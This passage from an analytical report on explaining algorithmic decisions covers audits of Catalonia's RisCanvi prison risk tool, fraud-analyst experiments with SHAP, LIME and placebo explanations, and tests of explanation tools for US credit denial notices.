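Trying every combination reduces the formula to a simple rule. If a score of exactly 5 counts as high, a convicted inmate is high-risk when at least three of the four problems apply, and someone awaiting trial is high-risk when at least two do. The inmate in the example would therefore be high-risk before trial with the same answers. Under this rule, lack of money affects the result exactly as much as a drug problem, although it adds fewer points and a feature attribution would rank it lower. A convicted inmate with three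 problems can see from the rule that disproving any one of them would change the result to low, while an inmate with all four would have to disprove two.

Some details are hard to guess without the formula. Dribia found that in the self-harm formula, a question mark in the answer on drug abuse adds three points, as many as a yes. An inmate who knew this would have good reason to ask staff to settle the answer. Age, sex and nationality can also add or subtract points, and a prison psychologist told AlgorithmWatch that the cut-offs differ by the same characteristics. Adding two points for members of a group is equivalent to lowering their cut-off by two.

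The documents do not always match the deployed tool. For the risk of breaking the terms of a sentence, Dribia found a screening cut-off of 3.20 in the documentation and 0.97 in the code. Anyone who rebuilt the tool from that document alone would give a low rating to some people the prison software rates high. Dribia rebuilt all ten formulas, one for each risk and version, and compared their results with the recorded ones. Six differed from the records in less than 1 percent of assessments, but the complete version for self-harm differed in 8 percent. An explanation based on that reconstruction would give the wrong risk level in those cases.

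### Two audits with different access

Eticas did not have the code or the prison service's internal data. Its auditors interviewed inmates, lawyers, psychologists and others, and compared risk factors with results in public data on about 3,600 people released in 2015. They found what they called arbitrary correlations between risk factors, and concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair. They also reported that inmates knew little about the tool and that many professionals who used it did not fully understand how it worked.

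Dribia read the code and analysed 220,672 assessments of 44,605 inmates from 2010 to 2021. It checked predictions of reoffending against records of people released in 2015 and followed until 2020. These were probably the same people as in Eticas's data, but Dribia could calculate how the current formulas would have rated them.

Given one randomly chosen person who reoffended and one who did not, the complete version of RisCanvi scored the reoffender higher about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It rated only 19 percent of people who reoffended as high-risk, along with 6 percent of those who did not. Counting medium-risk ratings as high raises these figures to 37 and 17 percent. Setting the cut-offs is a policy choice about which errors to accept.

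Dribia found no serious discriminatory bias in the complete version. However, among people who did not reoffend, Spaniards were almost twice as likely as foreigners to be rated high risk for general reoffending. The auditors did not count this as discrimination because they were looking for disadvantages to foreigners, women and people under 30. Singh and Castillo cite the same audit as evidence of significant differences between nationals and foreigners.

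Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the team that designed RisCanvi, told Desmarais that the tool reduces errors in release decisions. He also objected that it had changed substantially since 2015, the year of Eticas's data, and in 2016 had begun to distinguish between kinds of reoffending. Dribia's history of the tool only partly supports this objection. The formula for general reoffending dates from 2017 and came into use in 2019, so Eticas could not have tested it with results recorded in 2015. But the weights for violent reoffending, violence in prison and self-harm dated from 2010, and their cut-offs from 2011. For those three risks, the 2015 results came from formulas still in use when Dribia did its audit.

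The audits found that users do not learn the reasons for a result. Eticas heard this from professionals, and Dribia saw in a demonstration that the software does not clearly show why it assigned a risk level. Dribia recommends replacing the formulas with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and adding SHAP charts for each assessment. It produced sample charts for the replacement, but no staff tried them. The existing formulas hardly need SHAP, because the software could simply display the points.

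The replacement would also change which factors matter most to an inmate's score. In the current formula for general reoffending, uninterrupted time in prison and level of education carry the most weight, but neither is among the ten most important factors in Dribia's CatBoost model. An inmate who had been told for years to get more schooling might learn that the score now depends mostly on other factors.

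### Seventy-eight models for the same inmates

Singh and Castillo studied how much such a choice of model matters. They used data on 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019, including the 43 factors from each person's last assessment. The models predicted who would return to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. Each was a scoring system that only added whole-number points, so a worse answer could not lower a score.

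They ran the search for the most accurate system ten times. Starting from each result, they looked for other systems whose error was at most one percentage point higher and whose mistakes were spread as evenly as possible across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They collected 78 such systems and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

If *r* of *K* systems predict that a person will reoffend, the chance that two different systems picked at random agree about that person is

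$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{2\,r\,(K-r)}{K(K-1)}$$

Pairwise agreement between the systems averaged 91 percent over everyone in the test. All 78 systems agreed about nearly 70 percent of people, so agreement on the other 30 percent, some 560 people, must have averaged about 70 percent. A split of 14 systems against 64 gives that level of agreement, while an even split gives 49 percent. Most of the 560 had scores close to the cut-off.

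The predictions were yes-or-no, so the study does not show how often an inmate would move between RisCanvi's low, medium and high levels. Three levels have two cut-offs instead of one, so more people could be close to a cut-off.

Agreement could have been much lower. Singh and Castillo proved that it has a minimum, which depends on the systems' error rate. For an error rate of 35 percent, roughly that of the most accurate systems they found, the minimum is 54 percent. Agreement was higher than this because the systems tended to be wrong about the same people. But the 78 systems are only a sample of the possible ones, so even where they all agree, another equally accurate system might give the opposite answer.

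The systems agreed on most people even though they gave very different points to the same factors. Suppose one system gives 3 points for drug abuse and 1 for having no plans after release, while another does the reverse. Someone with both problems gets 4 points under either system. A faithful explanation would give drug abuse as the main reason for the score under the first system and the lack of plans under the second. Overcoming the drug problem would lower the score by 3 points under the first system but only 1 under the second. The inmate could not learn from either explanation why the prison service chose the system it uses.

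When the systems disagree about a person, the choice of system can determine that person's result. A full answer to "why am I high-risk?" would have to include this, for instance that 14 of 78 comparable systems gave the opposite result.

### Choosing the lowest risk

Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest score that any system in the pool assigns, so the prediction is no reoffending if even one system predicts it. They cite the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and point out that inmates lack the information to contest a score. The table shows the results for people released in 2019.

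| Method | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 84.3% | 5.2% |
| Most accurate single systems, average of ten | 17.0% | 43.0% |
| Lowest score among the 78 systems | 31.1% | 27.8% |

The rule would wrongly flag about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people than the single systems would, but miss about 77 more reoffenders. It would miss far fewer reoffenders than RisCanvi does, but wrongly flag about five times as many people. The rule is therefore lenient only compared with the other new models, and inmates could be worse off than now unless the prison service also raised the cut-off.

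An explanation could at least include the reason for using this particular system, which is that no other system in the pool gave the inmate a lower score. But someone still has to decide which systems belong in the pool, and adding more can lower an inmate's score but never raise it. As long as the pool stays the same, an inmate's progress can never raise the lowest score. But Singh and Castillo warn that an updated model may give less weight to the factors on which an inmate has improved, so that the progress no longer shows.

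### Predictions with and without a score

Singh and Castillo did not test users, but Portela, Castillo, Andrés Pueyo and colleagues did in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024), using a machine-learning version of RisCanvi in place of the real tool. The study included lay people recruited online, as well as students and practitioners of data science, criminology or social work, some of whom use RisCanvi professionally. Participants predicted whether a released person would return to prison for a new violent crime within two years.

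Participants saw the person's risk factors and made a prediction. Some then saw the model's score and could revise their answer. The score appeared either as a probability or as a comparison with other cases. No group saw an explanation of how the factors had produced the score, so the experiment tested only whether the score was useful.

All groups predicted more accurately with the score, and participants moved their predictions towards it, but the only statistically significant gains were those of students and professionals relative to lay participants. In discussions afterwards, professionals rejected a fully automated system but valued the tool for training, making assessments more uniform and double-checking difficult cases. An explanation might help most with double-checking, because a professional who disagrees with a score could see which answers had raised it.

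The experiment also recorded what participants thought before they saw the score. The prison service would need to record the same thing for its staff to find out how much of the 95 percent agreement is due to the tool's influence.

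## Fraud review: two experiments on one model in use

The experiment on RisCanvi's factors tested a score without an explanation. Two experiments on fraud review added explanations, under conditions unusually close to real use. They used the model that a large online merchant was running at the time, real payments to that merchant, and three professional analysts who knew the review system. Several of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they could use a deployed tool, although they could not change it.

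### The payments that analysts review

The merchant's model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It has 111 inputs, so nobody can read it like a points table. In a set of 231,362 transactions from autumn 2019, 82.1 percent scored low enough for automatic approval and 3.2 percent high enough for automatic refusal. The experiments used transactions from the band between the two cut-offs, where the model is least certain.

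For each transaction, an analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. In daily work, the analyst can approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. Analysts are assessed on both correctness and speed.

### The 2021 experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the three analysts 1,300 transactions in three stages. The analysts decided 200 cases from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the score as well, and then 900 with the score and an explanation. SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter each supplied the explanations for 300 of those 900 cases. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree and attributes the change in the prediction at each split to the input used there. Every explanation listed the six most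 influential inputs in plain words, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

| Information | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
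| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to the level of guessing. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had reported that it was not. The 2021 experiment is therefore weaker evidence for explanations than later descriptions suggest.

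It also measured how much explanation methods disagree about a deployed model. SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53 percent of their six inputs in common, SHAP and LIME 41 percent, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5 percent, which is between one and two inputs out of six. LIME used 34 of the 111 inputs across all its explanations, and one input appeared in almost 90 percent of them. An analyst who saw that input in nearly every case would learn little from it about what set a particular payment apart. The team did not check which method was most faithful.

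### Five changes for the 2024 experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model and the same three analysts, but changed the design to meet their own four requirements for a realistic test. The analysts saw no transaction twice.

They kept the real share of fraud in the review band, which is 15 percent. The artificial 50 percent had put the analysts in an odd position, because people who expect fraud to be rare will approve most payments and so miss much of it when it is common. The share of fraud also affects how accuracy ranks the different kinds of help. If *p* is the share of fraudulent payments, *c* the share of fraud caught and *w* the share of legitimate payments wrongly declined, then

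$$\text{accuracy} = p\,c + (1-p)(1-w)$$

Suppose 15 percent of the payments had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same share of fraud and wrongly declined the same share of legitimate payments as in 2021. Their accuracy would have been 77 percent with data only, 72 percent with the score, and between 78 and 80 percent with explanations. Accuracy would then have been higher with explanations than with data alone, although the analysts had behaved no differently. Approving every payment would have been more accurate than any of these, at 85 percent.

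The analysts could now also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their daily work. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that this person always decides correctly but needs ten minutes, so they counted each escalation as correct and added that time to its decision time.

Each arm (a set of cases with the same kind of information) had 500 transactions instead of 200 or 300. Two new arms showed placebo explanations. Finally, the money the merchant loses through wrong decisions replaced accuracy as the main measure of correctness.

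### Counting mistakes in dollars

Accuracy treats a missed fraud of $2,000 and a wrongly declined payment of $20 as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated the loss from wrong decisions as a share of what the merchant could have earned with perfect ones:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\sum_{\text{legitimate, declined}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v \;+\; \sum_{\text{fraud, approved}} \alpha\,v}{\sum_{\text{legitimate}} (1+\lambda)\,v}$$

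Here *v* is the value of a payment, and λ is what the customer will spend in later years, as a multiple of *v*. Customers came back 2.3 times a year on average, and the researchers set λ at 3. When an analyst declines a legitimate payment, the customer may use another card, so the merchant loses the sale with probability β = 0.5. The merchant loses the customer for good with probability δ = 0.1. A missed fraud costs α = 3 times the payment, which covers the goods, the card processor's fees, and the risk of attracting more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues print α as −3, but the formula adds up losses, so α has to be 3.

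The table applies these values to payments of $100.

| Payment | Decision | Result for the merchant | Counted as loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Approve | $100 now and $300 later | $0 |
| Legitimate | Decline | $320 expected instead of $400 | 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80 |
| Fraudulent | Decline | Nothing gained or lost | $0 |
| Fraudulent | Approve | $300 lost | $300 |

If these four payments were the whole test, the merchant could have earned $800 from the two legitimate ones. The two mistakes cost $380, so the loss would be 47.5 percent of the $800.

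Since a missed fraud costs almost four times as much as a wrongly declined payment of the same size, declining loses less money on average whenever the chance of fraud is above 80/380, or 21 percent. An analyst who aimed for the highest accuracy would decline only above 50 percent. The formula also gives two reference points for judging the results. Declining everything would lose 20 percent, and approving everything would lose about 13 percent if fraudulent and legitimate payments have the same average value.

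The values of α and the other parameters are estimates based on data and talks with the analysts, so the researchers repeated the calculation with many other combinations, including penalties for missed fraud ranging from one to six times the payment. They found no significant difference in loss between any of the arms in any of these combinations.

### Slower and surer, but no better

The last column of the table shows the average time minus the ten-minute penalties, which is roughly how long the analysts spent on a case.

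| Information | Loss | Fraud caught | Escalated | Seconds per case | Seconds without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 44 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 49 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42 |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49 |
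| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 53 |

The score cut the average time from 79 to 51 seconds. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations, so most of the saving depends on the assumption that a senior analyst needs ten minutes. The analysts' own work took about 6 seconds less. Accuracy rose from 76.6 to 82.2 percent, mainly because the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments. They caught about as much fraud as before, so the loss barely changed.

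This contradicts the 2021 result, where the score lowered accuracy. The different share of fraud cannot explain this, since the 2021 analysts would still have been less accurate with the score than without it if 15 percent of the payments had been fraudulent. Chance may have played a part, because the 2021 figure for the score is based on only 100 fraudulent and 100 legitimate payments. The analysts' growing experience with the experiment may also have contributed.

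None of the three explanation methods significantly changed the loss, accuracy or escalation rate compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by 16 and 14 seconds per case. LIME added 6 seconds, which was not a significant increase. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts do, so the explanations take time to read but contain little the analysts did not already know.

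The analysts nevertheless felt more confident. After each decision, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They chose the top rating in 12 percent of cases with the data alone, 24 percent with the score, 27 percent with SHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. The analysts also rated the available information more highly with explanations. LIME produced both the highest confidence and the highest loss, though the difference in loss may be due to chance.

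If the analysts had acted on this confidence, they should have escalated fewer payments, but they did not. In interviews afterwards, they said the explanations had helped them find the parts of a transaction that deserved attention. They wanted to know how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions, and wanted the screen to show the relevant data more prominently. Both requests concern the review work rather than the model, and a more faithful list of six inputs would not meet either one.

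### Random and irrelevant explanations

The placebo arms tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) traces the idea of "placebic" information to the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people accept an uninformative excuse when the inconvenience is small.

Amarasinghe and colleagues built two kinds of placebo. One was a plausible-looking list of six inputs picked at random from those available to the model. The other listed true but useless facts, such as the last two digits of the card number or the number of cents in the price. In both, each line was randomly colored red or green. The analysts saw the two kinds mixed together so they would not get one useless list after another.

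The placebos led to about the same loss as the real explanations. Without the escalation penalties, the analysts spent at least as long on cases with placebos as on cases with SHAP, so the extra time seems to come from having another panel to look at. The analysts declined fewer payments with SHAP and LIME than with the score alone, but they declined equally few with the placebos, so the content of the explanations probably did not cause that change either.

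The analysts were, however, significantly less confident with placebos than with real explanations, and about as confident as with the score alone. They also rated the information as worse than when they had only the transaction data, although the same data were still on the screen. They could evidently tell real explanations from placebos, but they did not make better decisions with the real ones.

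### What three analysts and 75 frauds can show

Each arm had 500 transactions, of which 15 percent, or only about 75, were fraudulent. The analysts caught 49 percent of the frauds with the score alone and 38 percent with SHAP. The 95 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from about 27 points worse with SHAP to about 5 points better, so the difference is not statistically significant. A large benefit from SHAP is unlikely, but SHAP could have caused the analysts to miss much more fraud.

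Analysts caught a smaller share of fraud with each of the five kinds of explanation, real or placebo, than with the score alone. The gap was widest for irrelevant facts, at 19 points. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the placebo results as similar to the others, but with 75 frauds per arm, chance would produce a gap that wide in only about one comparison in 50. The gap is less surprising given that it is the largest of five, but it is still worth testing in a larger experiment, because useless explanations may distract analysts from fraud they would otherwise notice.

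The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order. They saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. Practice may therefore explain some of the time they saved once they had the score, and unfamiliarity may explain some of the delay with SHAP. Their confidence grew from stage to stage, as it would with practice, but it fell with the placebos, which suggests that practice was not the only cause.

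The same three analysts made all the decisions. A statistical model that allowed for differences between them confirmed the effects on time, but it cannot show how other analysts would react. These three were all the analysts the merchant had available for this work, but the result is only weak evidence for a different merchant with 50 analysts, some of them new. The test also used past payments, gave the analysts no feedback, and covered only the band where the fraud model's scores are uncertain. An explanation might be more useful for a payment that the model scores at 900 because of a data error, but the experiment included no such payments.

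### Eight versions of SHAP

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested explanations with more people, but in a setting further from a deployed tool. They recruited 37 participants, including 5 professional fraud analysts, and collected 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets: one of real card payments, two on credit, one on income and one on risks in pregnancy. The researchers trained their own models on each dataset as stand-ins for deployed ones. However, the review screen resembled professional software, and the team connected one version of it to a real fraud-review system.

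The study compared eight ways of calculating Shapley values. They differ only in how they fill in missing inputs, which Merrick and Taly had shown affects the share of the score assigned to each input. Participants always saw the model's score. For some cases they got no explanation, and for the others they got a bar chart of the four largest shares with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

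The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no change from having no explanation for confidence and accuracy, and the average of all participants' ratings for clarity. A ratio of 1.58 would raise a person's chance of reporting strong confidence from 50 to 61 percent.

| How the method fills in missing inputs | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
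| With average values | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| With any value in the possible range | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| With values taken together from a real case | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| With each value drawn separately from real cases | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| With values from similar cases | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| With values from an altered case that gets another result | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| With values from cases in a chosen range of scores | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

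No version changed accuracy significantly. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". All eight ratios are above 1, but the authors single out only three as substantial, those for average values, similar cases and altered cases. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For someone who is right 75 percent of the time without an explanation, the result for the best version in the table is compatible with accuracy from 71 to 84 percent.

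Participants were wrong much more often when the model's score was wrong. They may have followed the score, or the same cases may be hard for both people and models. Because confidence rose and accuracy did not, the researchers see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Higher confidence alone does not prove automation bias. Proving it would require showing that people accept wrong scores more often when an explanation comes with them.

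### Standard metrics and what people find clear

The audit also tested whether computed measures of explanation quality predict how people react. One such measure assesses faithfulness by deletion. The program removes a case's inputs one by one, starting with the one with the largest share, and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. If the explanation identifies the inputs that matter, the first few removals should have the greatest effect.

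Another measures sparsity, meaning how far the shares concentrate on a few inputs. For shares φ₁ to φ_d, it is

$$\frac{|\phi_1| + \dots + |\phi_d|}{\sqrt{\phi_1^2 + \dots + \phi_d^2}}$$

The result is 1 if one input has the whole share and 2 if four inputs share it equally, so a lower number means a sparser explanation. Researchers commonly assume that people find sparse explanations easier to understand.

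None of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. The version that fills in zeros did best on the deletion test, but participants found it the most confusing. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. Because the chart always displayed four bars, this result concerns how unequal the bars were and does not show whether a list of four inputs is easier to use than one of ten.

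A measure of faithfulness can still be valid if it fails to predict clarity, since people may find a false explanation perfectly clear. No version made participants more accurate, so there was no difference in usefulness for the measures to predict. The audit gives good reason not to choose a method for analysts by its deletion score, but it does not show which measure would identify a useful explanation.

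### When confidence rises

Other experiments have found the same gap between confidence and performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI prediction, and then an explanation. They were right 37.0 percent of the time alone and 48.8 percent at the end. The explanation did not make them more accurate than the prediction already had, but it significantly raised their confidence, though looking at the same question again might also have raised it.

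In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged the size of a model's errors using SHAP shares. Some also read a text that a language model had written about the case, and others read a placebo, a text about a different case. Accuracy was 45 percent without a text, 48 percent with the right text and 46 percent with the placebo, and these differences were well within chance. The right text raised confidence significantly, and the placebo raised it by an amount close to significance. The two texts did not differ significantly.

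The merchant's analysts, by contrast, were less confident with placebos. They knew the work, and a house number is obviously not a sign of fraud. A fluent paragraph about the wrong case may be harder to recognise as a placebo. The random inputs looked more plausible, but the analysts saw them mixed with the irrelevant ones and may have learned to distrust both.

Explanations do not always raise confidence. Daish and colleagues found no significant change in confidence in their parole experiment, where participants were slightly more confident alone than with either kind of help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 without an explanation, and 5.70 and 5.78 with two kinds of explanation. Participants in that study were more confident when the AI's advice was correct and when the system's stated certainty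 was high.

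## Credit denials and tax audits: do explanations name the right factors?

The merchant's fraud analysts could look at a payment and ignore an explanation that seemed wrong. Rejected borrowers in the United States cannot see inside the lender's model, so if the lender gives them the wrong reasons, they may try to improve something that had little to do with the decision. A wrong explanation could similarly lead tax auditors to check the wrong line of a tax return.

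The right factors to name differ between credit denials and tax audits. A lender must name the factors that led to its own decision, even if they predict default poorly. An auditor wants to know where the taxpayer misreported and uses the model's score only to help find out.

### The principal reasons for a denial

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, US lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons for turning them down, and for some offers on worse terms. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, summarise the rules for these adverse action notices. The regulations discourage listing more than four reasons, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Lenders do not have to describe their decision rules or say whether a factor was too high or too low, so an applicant who reads "number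 of accounts" may not know whether to open or close one.

The regulations also let the lender choose the method. It may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, with those who only just passed, or with another benchmark that gives similar results. For example, a scorecard might give an applicant 20 points for payment record and 10 for length of credit history. The average applicant gets 50 and 25, so by that benchmark the applicant loses 30 points on payment record and 15 on credit history. Those who only just passed get 30 and 30, so by that benchmark the losses are 10 and 20, and length of credit history becomes the main reason. Merrick and Taly examined this choice of reference for SHAP. In a model with many inputs, the choice can change which factors make the list of four.

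Lenders usually translate the inputs that drove a score into broader reason codes. The regulations suggest some codes, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A notice can therefore be wrong because the explanation method picked the wrong inputs or because the lender translated them incorrectly.

### Where the guidance stands in December 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reminded lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they must validate the accuracy of any method they use to explain complex models, but it did not specify how. In September 2023 the agency added that the reasons lenders give for denying credit must be specific even if they surprise the applicant, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

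The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, when it revoked nearly 70 guidance documents (Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*). Lenders still have to give reasons, because the statutes and Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, require it. But they no longer have the circular's explicit reminder to validate their explanation methods. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the agency issued a new circular with much the same message on 5 May 2026. That claim is unconfirmed, and because the two circulars are so similar, Liput may have misdated the withdrawn one.

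Two organisations sued on 29 October 2026 because the CFPB had removed or narrowed three of Regulation B's protections, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The suit is about equal access to credit.

Some states are adding their own rules. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data used to deny them a loan, and let them correct errors. The new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing all the data helps people find errors, but if the model has hundreds of inputs, they still need an explanation to learn which ones mattered.

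### Nine tools, the same rejected applicants

Blattner and colleagues tested whether tools on the market can identify the inputs behind a credit rejection. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran the study with professors at Stanford. Seven companies took part. Five supplied tools that identified factors behind individual rejections, and a sixth supplied one that only looked for ways an applicant could gain approval. The researchers added four open-source tools that also identified factors, for a total of nine.

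Four of the nine picked the inputs with the largest positive SHAP shares, meaning those that raised the applicant's predicted risk most. Two picked the inputs with the largest shares regardless of sign, and three used LIME. Ignoring the sign can put the wrong reason in a rejection notice. If a long credit history lowers someone's risk by 9 points and late payments raise it by 8, a tool that ignores the sign will name the credit history as the main reason for the denial.

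The researchers tested all the tools on the same models, which they had trained on records from one of the three main US credit bureaus. The models predicted whether people who applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012 would default within two years of opening one. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs. Two complex ones, a larger neural network and XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees), used 652. Given one person who defaulted and one who did not, XGBoost rated the defaulter as riskier 87 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the logistic regression.

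The researchers assumed that a lender would reject anyone with a predicted default risk above 10 percent. They drew 3,000 people whom XGBoost would reject and used each tool to estimate which four inputs had contributed most to each rejection.

### Look-alikes and changed inputs

Nobody knew the right four inputs, so Blattner and colleagues designed two tests that do not require knowing them. The first test checks whether the model would also reject another person with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If the model would accept many such people, something other than those four inputs must have mattered.

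The second test changes the four named inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and records how far the predicted risk falls. It also does this with four random inputs and with the four inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. Changing the inputs named by a good tool should lower the predicted risk more than changing either of the other sets.

The table shows averages for each group of tools. Lower is better in the first column of results, and a larger drop in risk is better in the second.

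| Model and method | Look-alikes the model would accept | Change in predicted risk, in points | Applicants below the 10 percent line after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex models: LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex models: random inputs | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression: SHAP, largest increases in risk | 9% | −7 | 9% |
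| Logistic regression: LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression: random inputs | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, the four SHAP tools that ranked inputs by how much they raised the risk clearly passed. The inputs they picked beat both the random and the correlated ones every time. LIME did little better than random choice. Changing the inputs it picked reduced the risk more than changing random ones in only 56 percent of comparisons, and the worst LIME tool had a higher rate of acceptable look-alikes than random inputs, 42 percent against 33. The two SHAP tools that ignored whether an input raised or lowered the risk fell in between, with a look-alike rate of about 19 percent.

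The average risk rose slightly when the researchers changed LIME's inputs, possibly because this version of the test also made unfavourable changes when no favourable one was available. A version without those changes gave similar results overall.

The two tests give different results for the logistic regression. The inputs SHAP selected were better at identifying people whom the model would reject, but changing the inputs LIME selected lowered the risk more. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME benefits because it fits a straight line, which suits a simple model. Average drops in risk ranged from 1 to 17 points across the four SHAP tools, so a lender can't assume that a tool works well on its model just because the tool uses SHAP.

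The tests can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model uses late credit card payments but not late car loan payments, and an explanation tool wrongly names the car loan payments as the reason for a denial. People who pay late on a car loan often pay late on their credit cards too, so the model would reject most of the look-alikes and the tool would pass the first test. It would fail the second, because changing the car loan payments has no effect on the model's decision.

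The second test also has a weakness, because it may change a borrower's record of payments 30 days late without changing the 60-day and 90-day records. When the best tools were applied to the complex models, these would reject 96 percent of the look-alikes, but changing the four inputs brought only 13 percent of applicants below the cutoff for rejection. The four inputs were good at identifying the kind of person the models reject, but they accounted for only a small part of that person's risk.

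### How often two tools give the same reasons

Blattner and colleagues then counted how many of the four inputs any two tools had in common for the same applicant and model. They repeated the count after grouping the inputs in three ways. The first used 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency. The second used four loan products: mortgages, home equity credit lines, credit cards, and all loans together. The third combined the two, which gave 56 groups.

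The table gives the average number of matches out of four for the complex models. The last row gives the number of matches expected if two tools picked at random and all groups were equally large.

| Pairs of tools | Exact inputs | 56 groups | 14 groups | 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 1.79 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.10 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.41 |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 2.15 |

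On the complex models, even the best tools agreed on fewer than two of the four inputs on average, compared with 2.38 on the logistic regression. The published averages imply that a SHAP tool and a LIME tool shared only about 0.35 inputs on the complex models, so switching tools would replace almost the whole list of reasons.

In their summary, Blattner and colleagues write that grouping inputs resolves most of the disagreement among the good tools, but their figures support this only for the four loan products. Without groups, the best tools disagreed on 2.21 of four inputs. The 14 groups removed about a fifth of that disagreement, and the four products removed about three fifths. With only four products to choose from, though, two tools that picked at random would also match on more than half of their reasons. A notice that says "credit card" also tells an applicant very little.

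Using the 14 groups increased agreement more for the LIME tools than for the good SHAP tools, even though the LIME tools' choices were hardly better than random. Agreement after grouping is therefore not evidence that the reasons are right.

The researchers also measured how closely the named inputs were correlated, on a scale from 0 to 100, by comparing the inputs at the same position on two tools' lists. The good SHAP tools averaged 45 on the complex models, against 17 for random pairs. However, two tools that list the same input in the same position presumably score 100 there. These tools shared 45 percent of their inputs, which could produce an average of 45 even if the rest were unrelated.

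Changing the model also changes the reasons given. When the good SHAP tools explained the two complex models for the same person, only 30 percent of the inputs they listed were the same. The differing lists can both be correct, since each should describe its own model. Still, a person whom two lenders reject using the same credit record may get two largely different lists, much like an inmate scored by two of Singh and Castillo's equally accurate systems.

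### A reason is not a route to approval

The companies also had to suggest changes that would get each applicant approved within 12 months. US law does not require these suggestions, but many people would hope to find them in a rejection notice.

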